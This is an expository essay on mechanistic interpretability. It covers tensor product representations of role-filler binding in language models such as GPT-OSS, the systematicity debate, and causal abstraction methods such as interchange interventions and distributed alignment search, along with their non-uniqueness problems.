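In the late 1980s, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. Each item is a filler, each position is a role, and multiplication binds the two. For a filler vector f and a role vector r, the tensor product f ⊗ r is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢrⱼ. With subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), there are four possible pairs:

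| Pair | Matrix |
|---|---|
| cats as subject | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| cats as object | [0, 1; 0, 0] |
| dogs as subject | [0, 0; 1, 0] |
| dogs as object | [0, 0; 0, 1] |

A sentence is the sum of its pairs, so the two sentences now differ:

- "cats chase dogs" = [1, 0; 0, 1]
- "dogs chase cats" = [0, 1; 1, 0]

We find the subject by multiplying the matrix by the subject vector, a step Smolensky called unbinding. The first matrix gives (1, 0), the vector for cats, and the second gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs.

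With these vectors, each number in the matrix stands for one pair, which is unusual. Suppose the object vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead. "Cats chase dogs" becomes [1, 0; 0.6, 0.8], and multiplying by the subject vector gives (1, 0.6), which is the cats vector plus 0.6 times the dogs vector. We can still recover the subject exactly by multiplying by (1, −0.75), because that vector's dot product is 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Every role has an unbinding vector like this as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

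### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Smolensky offered tensor products as a way to design networks, but suggested in 1990 that networks might also learn them without help. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this idea. The group includes Smolensky, and its method, DISCOVER, has four steps:

1. Take a trained network and keep its weights fixed.
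2. Decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
3. Train a formula to predict the network's activation vector h from those pairs: ĥ = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.
4. Put ĥ in place of h, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output is still right.

Training the formula finds one vector for each filler, one for each role, and the values of W and b. W turns the matrix into a list of the right length and may also stretch or rotate it. The formula must use the same vectors for every input, so a network that stored its information differently could easily fail the fourth step.

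McCoy and colleagues first studied small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. They trained ten copies of each of four architectures, including a recurrent network and a transformer, on each task, and then compared several sets of roles. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks produced the right output from the formula's vectors at least 97 per cent of the time on average, for every architecture and task. When all letters had the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, the outputs were mostly wrong.

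The best roles also depended on the task. For recurrent networks that reversed lists, counting positions from the right worked nearly as well as counting from both ends, while counting from the left worked poorly. Sorting letters alphabetically doesn't require their original order, and a plain sum fitted networks trained on this task fairly well. These differences can't be explained by some formulas having more roles, and so more numbers to adjust. When the networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists, the 729 roles based on a letter's neighbours always did worse than the 21 based on its position counted from both ends.

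### The full stop in seven language models

The vector at a sentence's final full stop comes close to being a language model's vector for the whole sentence, because that is the first position where the model has access to all of it. McCoy and colleagues took these vectors from seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. For each model, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the vector.

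For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was right every time, even when it received the formula's vectors instead. The roles were subject, verb and object, but in such sentences the subject is always the second word and the object always the fifth, so the roles could equally be word positions.

More varied sentences separate the two possibilities. On these, roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked much better than grammatical roles, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to store mainly the position of each word, with who did what computed in later steps. This may help explain why Denning and colleagues found that swapping the people in a sentence changed a model's vectors less than putting the sentence into the passive, which moves the same words and adds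 others.

The decoder often did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones it was trained on. For complex sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it was right 96 per cent of the time with the formula's vectors and 71 per cent with the model's own. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the formula gives a clean version of a structure that is noisy in the model. That is plausible, but the formula also starts from the actual words of the sentence, so it can supply a word that the model's vector has lost.

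### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

A separate decoder can extract information that the model never uses, so in a second experiment McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS produce the answers itself. It did arithmetic with three numbers, chose valid conclusions from pairs of premises, and worked out what short Python programs would return. It also rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions.

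They replaced the vectors of all the input tokens that differed between examples, at every layer, and GPT-OSS wrote its answers from the replacements. Its average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below normal, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Its normal accuracy was 76 per cent on the logic task and at least 94 per cent on the others.

Under the successful formula, each token's vector contains that token and all earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", for instance, the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in a role that means roughly "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". The formula did less well when each vector contained only its own token, which suggests that GPT-OSS combines several role-filler pairs in one vector.

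The main limit is that the researchers supplied the roles, using their knowledge of each task. The Python task has 3,771 roles, one of which stands for the second letter in the list called y. The roles may also make more distinctions than the model does. If a network records only each letter's position from the left, a formula that uses positions from both ends will fit it too, because the formula can learn to ignore the positions from the right. Good results therefore show that the chosen roles are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but some of them may be unnecessary. In a 2020 study of a recurrent network, Soulos and colleagues used a method that learned the roles itself, but nobody has yet done this for the GPT-OSS tasks.

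### Pairs that the formula never saw

The results so far don't rule out a separate, unrelated vector for every pair. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, W can give each pair any vector, and the formula becomes a look-up table. McCoy and colleagues showed this by building a network with a random vector for each pair, which the formula reproduced well.

They then withheld some letter-position pairs while training the formula. For example, the training data might include C in other positions but never as the third letter. The formula can work out the missing vector from what it has learned about C and about third place if the network combines letters and positions in a regular way, but not if each pair has its own unrelated vector. It failed this test on the network with random vectors and passed it on one built from tensor products.

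Even without any regularity, some answers would be right by chance. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and A, C and D never appeared in those places in the data used to fit the formula. The places of the other three letters are known, so three letters remain for three gaps. There are 3! = 6 ways to fill them, so a guess is right one time in six. With n unseen pairs, the chance is 1/n!, which is 50 per cent for two pairs and about 4 per cent for four.

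The formula did much better than this on nearly all the letter networks, on the middle layers of all seven language models, and on five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS. The exception was arithmetic, where accuracy in a preliminary test with two unseen pairs was 43 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

For the language models' full stops, the formula's success depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than it needed. In tests on three models, accuracy on unseen pairs was zero without the penalty and 86 to 90 per cent with it. The penalty makes it harder for the formula to memorise pairs separately, but it can't create a regularity that the model lacks. These results are therefore the best evidence that the models bind words to roles systematically, at least in the fixed sentence patterns and lists tested.

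### Editing one constituent

If a sentence's vector is a sum of pairs, we can change one pair and leave the rest alone. In the toy example, we can subtract "dogs as object" from "cats chase dogs" and add "cats as object":

[1, 0; 0, 1] − [0, 0; 0, 1] + [0, 1; 0, 0] = [1, 1; 0, 0]

The result is "cats chase cats". In a real network, the two vectors come from the formula, and the edit usually changes every number in the activation vector.

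McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended new answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Some edits changed a filler, such as replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. In the Python task, other edits changed which function the program called (95 per cent success) or how many times it repeated a list (100 per cent).

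Other edits changed a modifier's role. When the model had read "The economists stopped the polite tourists", an edit could move "polite" to the subject, so that the model continued as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to rewrite sentences in the present tense, this worked for 98 per cent of adjectives and 96 per cent of relative clauses. Moving a relative clause can also require a different verb form, such as "recommend" instead of "recommends", and the model made that change too.

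A sceptic might suspect that these edits only alter a word's place in the sequence. To check, the researchers compared two sentences, shown here in the present tense:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences. But in the first it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second from the object to a phrase about the object. If only place mattered, the edit made for one sentence should work on the other. Across eight such comparisons, the matching edits worked 94 to 100 per cent of the time, while the swapped ones worked 0 to 61 per cent of the time, mostly less than 10 per cent. GPT-OSS therefore represents sentence structure as well as word order during these tasks, even though word order dominated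 the vectors at full stops.

Most of these edits changed the vectors at many positions. When the researchers edited only the vectors at the words involved, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly at the word itself and to spread information about structure over many tokens. Someone who studied only the vector at "cats" could therefore identify the word but miss much of the information that the cats are doing the chasing.

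### Is the systematicity challenge met?

Fodor and McLaughlin's first complaint about Smolensky's account was that the parts of his vectors are imaginary and so can't cause anything. The edits are good evidence against this, because subtracting one pair and adding another changes the model's answer predictably, although the pair has no neuron of its own. A classicist could reply that only the whole vector causes anything. But the formula uses the same vector for "polite as subject" in every sentence, and it would be strange for this to keep working if the model's responses didn't depend at all on such parts.

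The experiments don't show how a network computes these vectors or which later steps respond to a given pair. An ordinary transformer has no step that explicitly takes the tensor product of a word and a role, so it must reach a similar result another way.

The second complaint was that one systematic network doesn't explain why minds are always systematic. Hadley traces this complaint to a principle of nomological necessity, which requires systematicity to follow as a matter of law. Hadley doubts that any existing network would do better than Smolensky's if that principle is right.

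Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend this demand for an explanation. They imagine a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would produce the right behaviour, and might even be the most efficient way to build such a mind, but it wouldn't explain why every mind in the group has all four. Analysing the sentences into a, b and R explains this, because the four sentences are all the ways of combining those parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas credit Smolensky's tensor products with an analogue of these parts, but think that ordinary networks, not designed to behave like symbol systems, still offer no such explanation.

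Goodale and Mascarenhas's main target is a 2023 paper by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who said they had met the challenge with a small transformer. Lake and Baroni trained it on many invented languages in which some words name colours and others are instructions, such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas gave the transformer 100 new phrases and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62 per cent when the colour it had to generalise to was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. It could learn words for repeating something between two and eight times, as in its training, but not nine times or once.

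Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also found unsystematic errors in this transformer, which sometimes treated a word for "twice" as if it meant "three times". They point out that 179 of its 200 test languages used combinations of rules that had already appeared in training, with only the words and colours changed. They want researchers to show that a network is systematic by either examining its internal representations directly or testing it thoroughly on unfamiliar inputs.

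Both papers predate McCoy and colleagues' results and test a small specialised network, so they are weak evidence about how systematic large language models are. DISCOVER provides something close to the direct examination that Woydt and colleagues ask for. Woydt and colleagues also require operations sensitive to structure. The edits with "popular" suggest that GPT-OSS has such operations, but don't identify them.

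The demand for an explanation is harder to meet. Four architectures of the letter networks learned tensor-product structure from many different starting weights, so the result isn't a fluke of one network. This is a step towards what Chalmers said connectionists needed to show, which is that normal development leads to systematic networks. But the networks that sorted letters mostly relied on a plain sum, so the structure depends on the task. The training tasks and languages are also systematic, and this may be where the networks' structure comes from.

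Another limitation is that McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs from the formula but not from the networks, which had been free to learn from every combination. In a 2020 study, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen did withhold combinations from networks, and those trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might learn regular vectors only for the pairs in its training data. Such a network would pass the DISCOVER tests but still have trouble with a new pair, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn said doesn't happen in human thought. The second complaint therefore still stands, although the first now looks weak.

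The findings also fit the classicists' reply that training has built a symbol system inside the network. McCoy and colleagues prefer Smolensky's view that networks only approximate one, partly because about 10 per cent of their edits to GPT-OSS failed. That evidence isn't very strong, since the researchers may have caused some of the failures by choosing slightly wrong roles.

### Consequences for single features

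A tensor product representation is still a sum, with one term for each role-filler pair. The linear representation hypothesis can therefore accommodate it by counting "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two features, but the hypothesis does not describe the part that these features share.

Zhang and McCoy show what this means for sparse autoencoders. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 nouns and 5 verbs. A dictionary with one latent for each word in each role needs 159 latents, because every noun can be a subject or an object. They built such a dictionary directly from a tensor product formula, which needs only 82 word vectors and 3 role vectors. If M is the matrix for a sentence and u the unbinding vector for a role, the activity of the latent for filler f in that role is

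s = f · (Mu)

We find what fills the role and compare it with f. The researchers checked how often each latent was more active on sentences containing its role-filler pair than on sentences without it. Across six models, the average was between 95 and 100 per cent, compared with 73 to 98 per cent for ordinary sparse autoencoders. The comparison favours the formula because the researchers specified the pairs in advance. Still, it shows that a dictionary can have accurate latents for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" without indicating that both involve the same actor.

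Probes can hide the same relation, because a probe for the subject and a probe for the object look like separate discoveries. Zhang and McCoy built both from a single formula, using the same word vectors with different unbinding vectors. These probes were about as accurate as ones trained separately.

Steering makes it clearer how a role differs from an ordinary feature. In the toy example, we add [−1, 1; 0, 0] to turn cats from subject into object, and [0, 0; −1, 1] to do the same for dogs. No single matrix does both, so this representation has no "object" direction that works for every word. A dictionary of directions could contain every word-role pair and still have no separate entry for the role. The role is more like an operation that puts a word's vector in the part of the space reserved for objects.

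This is a reason to look for units other than single additive features, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that some of the units that affect a model's behaviour are products of a filler and a role. But McCoy and colleagues, like Zhang and McCoy, chose inputs with obvious fillers and roles. Even for simple sentences, the formula left up to 40 per cent of the variation in the language models' full-stop vectors unexplained. Much of what a model represents may not need binding. The language or mood of a whole text, for example, has no particular position in a structure, so a plain direction may be enough to represent it.

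## Levels of description and whether only one is correct

Yao and colleagues could explain why Pythia-1b writes "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" with 18 neurons and an attention head, or with a single direction in that head's output. Someone else could describe the same computation by splitting the model's weights into parts. Perhaps at most one of these descriptions is right, or perhaps they are all right at different levels of detail.

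### One decomposition or several

Many researchers write as if a network has one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues collect examples, such as Bereska and Gavves describing the aim of finding "the true, disentangled features". If such a set exists, the way sparse autoencoder latents split in larger dictionaries suggests that nobody has found it yet.

Williams and colleagues question this assumption by comparing networks with living things. Biologists explain an animal through its organs, its cells and its molecules. In an account of how a brain works, a neuron's firing can count as one simple step, but another mechanism, made of channels that open and close in the cell, produces that firing. Neither mechanism is more real than the other. Explanatory pluralism is the view that science often needs several models of the same thing, each suited to a different aim.

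The biological case is easy, though, because its levels nest. Every organ consists of cells, so an account of the organ can't really compete with an account of its cells. Dictionaries of latents don't nest so neatly. A small dictionary may have a latent for all female words, while a larger one has a latent for all female words except "Lily". The two dictionaries divide up the same activations at roughly the same level, so showing that both can be correct takes a further argument.

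Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a position in between. They think a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", the series of internal computations that takes it from input to output. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's own, layer by layer. But the best explanation also depends on who wants it. Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour, and different people find different concepts easy to understand. Many descriptions of the same computation can therefore be good, but judging their faithfulness requires a test of whether their steps match the network's.

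### Swapping a partial sum

In one sense, we already know every cause inside a network, because we have all its weights. But a long list of multiplications doesn't help anyone understand the network, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simpler algorithm is a correct summary of those details. Scientists also use it to study the weather and the brain, but networks are much easier to experiment on, because researchers can measure and change every number exactly.

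Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might do this in either of two ways:

- compute a + b, then add c
- compute b + c, then add a

Both algorithms give 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and they agree on all other inputs, so testing the network on more inputs can't show which one it uses. If we find a neuron that seems to store the partial sum, we can perform an interchange intervention by saving that neuron's activation from a run on 4, 5 and 7 and inserting it into a run on 1, 2 and 3.

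| Neuron stores | Value for 1, 2, 3 | Value for 4, 5, 7 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 5 | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

The swap is a case of activation patching, but here we can also predict the exact result under each algorithm by making the same swap in the algorithm. We have to choose the inputs carefully. A neuron that stored a + c would also lead to 13, since 11 + 2 = 13. If we take the value from a run on 4, 6 and 9 instead, the result is 13 if the neuron stores a + b, 15 if it stores a + c, and 16 if it stores b + c.

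The general definition needs a map τ, which translates the network's internal state into values of the algorithm's variables. Let N(x; i) be the state of the network on input x after an intervention i, and A(x; j) the state of the algorithm after the corresponding intervention j. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for all the interventions we allow,

τ(N(x; i)) = A(x; j)

In words, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then making the change in the algorithm. In practice, researchers try many swaps and report the share in which the two outputs match, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

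The definition of causal abstraction is all or nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that explanations can be partly right, and treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. The accuracy score helps to measure partial correctness, but a score of 90 per cent doesn't identify which part of the algorithm is wrong.

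### Distributed alignment search

A partial sum may not have a neuron to itself. Let S stand for a + b, and suppose a layer has two neurons with the activations

h = (0.6S − 0.8c, 0.8S + 0.6c)

The next layer computes −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + c. The vector (h₁, h₂) is (−0.6, 4.2) for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and (−0.2, 11.4) for 4, 5 and 7. The table shows what happens when we copy different parts of the second vector into the first.

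| Part swapped | New vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (−0.2, 4.2) | 5.92 |
| Second neuron | (−0.6, 11.4) | 16.08 |
| Both neurons | (−0.2, 11.4) | 16 |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 9) | 12 |

Only the last swap gives 12. The score along (0.6, 0.8) is 3 in one run and 9 in the other, so we add 6 times that direction to the first vector. Swapping both neurons gives the answer for 4, 5 and 7, as if we had changed the input.

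Earlier methods tried out possible locations one at a time and assumed that each variable had its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* replaced this with distributed alignment search, which learns the location by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. Multiply the layer's activation vector by a matrix Q that rotates it.
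3. Replace the first k entries of the rotated vector with those from a run on another input, and rotate back.
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust Q to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure the accuracy on pairs of inputs that played no part in the training.

In our example, the first row of Q would end up as (0.6, 0.8), or the same direction reversed.

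The method has a definite answer to find here, since no search could find b + c in this layer. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce the same vector, because a + b is 3 in both. If we swapped in b + c = 12, the output should be 13 for the first input and 14 for the second, but a single vector can't produce both.

### More than one algorithm passes

Suppose a network copies a, b and c into three neurons and then adds all three in one step. If we replace the values of the first two neurons with those from a second input, the vector becomes (4, 5, 3) and the output is 12, as we would expect if the network computed a + b first. If we replace the last two instead, we get (1, 5, 7) and 13, as we would expect if it computed b + c first. Both algorithms pass this test for every possible pair of inputs, but the network uses neither, because it never computes a partial sum.

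In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how often this happens, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standard for a valid explanation. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

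Researchers can start by looking for a circuit and then interpret it. In this network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. When Méloux and colleagues read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. There are so many partly because researchers have to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. For example, if a neuron's activations for the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, it computes OR when the cutoff is between 0 and 1, but AND when the cutoff is between 1 and 2.

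Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms and found both in the network, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. In total, the two algorithms could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways. So none of the circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm or the algorithm's location was unique.

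As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the analysis started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four basic inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out explanations. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once, up to four, had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that models with many tasks also have fewer. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, and language models have redundant circuits too. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who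 expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

They offer several ways to respond. One is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, even if it isn't unique. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. Those who want a single explanation could demand more of it, for example that it account for the parts it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and it would be odd to reject a quite different account because it has one extra node.

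More interventions can also help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a case in which adding changes to single components to the original tests makes the explanation unique. In the copying network, changing only the middle neuron gives (1, 5, 3) and an output of 9. This reveals three separately adjustable numbers, more than either algorithm includes.

If several explanations pass every test, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends treating them as a class and claiming only what they all share.

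### When the map does the computing

The rotations in distributed alignment search are linear, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed maps of any complexity, as long as they are reversible. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, given a few assumptions:

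- There are at most countably many inputs, as there are with text.
- Every input produces a different activation vector at each layer, so no information about it is lost.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, a flexible enough map can recover the inputs from the activation vectors, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce a vector that makes the network give that output, so the algorithm is running in the map. This doesn't apply to our two-neuron layer because the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce the same activations there, which violates the second assumption.

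Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps. They used Pythia models and the indirect-object task, where the answer is "Mary" if "John" is repeated. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times. With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted models of every size they tried, including two that were too small to learn the task. It even fitted models with random weights, with 100 per cent accuracy. A good fit with a non-linear map therefore doesn't show that a network uses the algorithm to do the task.

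The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. These came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear results seem more believable, but that they can't formally justify the intuition. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so linear maps may learn some of the task too. Requiring linearity assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so the results can't be independent evidence for it. A linear search will also miss anything a network stores in the length of a vector.

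Testing a map on new inputs is a better check. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with another set. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. A map that has memorised how to handle "Mary" and "John" should fail on "Juana" and "Kristi", whereas one that has located a variable the model uses should still work. This check doesn't fully settle the matter, because their maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

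*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a reply to Sutter and colleagues, proposes taking the candidate variables from established theory, such as the rules of vowel harmony, which require the vowels in a word to match. This would reduce the number of hypotheses, but a model may not divide up language as linguists do.

### Neurons, latents and supervised directions

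If we fix the algorithm and the rules of the test, we can ask which kind of network part best matches the algorithm's variables. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares them on several tasks. For addition, the variable is the carried digit. In 17 + 25 = 42, we carry a 1, and in 30 + 47, we carry nothing. So if we replace the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the model should answer 32.

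They tried directions learned by distributed alignment search, ordinary neurons and the latents of sparse autoencoders. For neurons and latents, they trained a mask to select those that best matched the variable. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for Gemma 2 2B as a percentage averaged over layers.

| Variable | Learned directions | Neurons | Latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
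| Position of the right answer, simple questions | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| Carried digit | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

The learned directions usually did best, which is unsurprising because the method trains them to match the variable. Comparing neurons with latents is fairer because both went through the same selection, and the latents were usually no better than the neurons. This is a problem for the view that latents are the parts a model computes with. But the researchers had picked the variables in advance, and an autoencoder could still be useful for finding variables that nobody has thought of.

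No method did well on the carried digit. In Llama 3.1 8B, learned directions reached 66 per cent at the best layer, and neurons reached 64. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no variable for the carried digit, or may store it non-linearly. Feucht and colleagues later found that the same Llama model represents sums on circles, which makes it more plausible that the model doesn't add the way children learn to at school.

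One result fits the pluralist view that more than one level of description can be correct. In the circuit GPT-2 uses to choose between names such as "Mary" and "John", whole attention heads could separate the position of the repeated name from its identity, but parts of the heads did so with less error. Describing the circuit by its heads was therefore a reasonable approximation to a finer description.

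### Choosing the unit by the goal

In their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller and colleagues propose that researchers decide what they want to achieve before they choose a unit. They give four general criteria for a good unit: it uses little of the network (sparsity), covers a wide range of inputs (generality), affects the behaviour in question and little else (selectivity), and stays true to the original model (faithfulness). Improving one often makes another worse.

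- **To explain a behaviour**, people also have to understand the unit. Single directions are a good place to start, although finding them takes extra training, which can make them less faithful.
- **To test a hypothesis**, it matters less whether the unit is easy to understand, because the hypothesis already supplies its meaning. Spaces of several dimensions work well, but the search may create a concept that wasn't in the model.
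- **To edit or steer a model**, a whole layer may be enough.

A whole layer explains very little, because all the model's information about the input passes through it. In the two-neuron example, swapping the whole vector gave 16 regardless of what the layer stored.

This is sensible advice, but it only helps us choose between units that have already passed some test. Someone's purpose can make a single neuron's activity irrelevant or a rough description good enough, but it can't change the content of a neuron from a + b to b + c.

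### What pluralism has to rule out

A pluralist has to say what a description must do to count as correct. If suiting somebody's purpose were enough, pluralism would have no content, and Sutter and colleagues' random networks would all be solving the "Mary" and "John" task.

An explanation of a network has to simplify it. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* holds that good explanations compress what we observe by exploiting regularities in it. Treating the entire network as one unit is perfectly faithful but doesn't compress anything.

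The network itself must also perform the computation that the description attributes to it. Researchers should therefore state how complicated a map between the network and the description they allow, and run the same search for a match on a network with random weights. If that search also succeeds, the match in the trained network is poor evidence for the description.

The description must also hold for inputs and interventions other than those used to find it. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, describes a network with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, whose output depends on X₁. If we only run the network on (0, 0) and (1, 1), X₂ can be the cause in a causal abstraction of it, but that description predicts the wrong output for a new input such as (0, 1). A description may be meant only for certain inputs, but that limit has to be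 part of the claim.

Two descriptions can't both be right if they predict different results for the same intervention. Dennett accepted such conflicts between interpretations of a person's beliefs, but researchers who study a network's mechanisms don't have to, because they can carry out the swap. If one researcher thinks a neuron stores a + b and another thinks it stores b + c, an output of 12 or 13 will show that at least one of them is wrong. The two descriptions of the copying network don't conflict, because one is about the first two neurons and the other is about the last two. Both can be right as partial summaries of a network that adds three numbers, as long as neither researcher claims to have found the only way to group the numbers.
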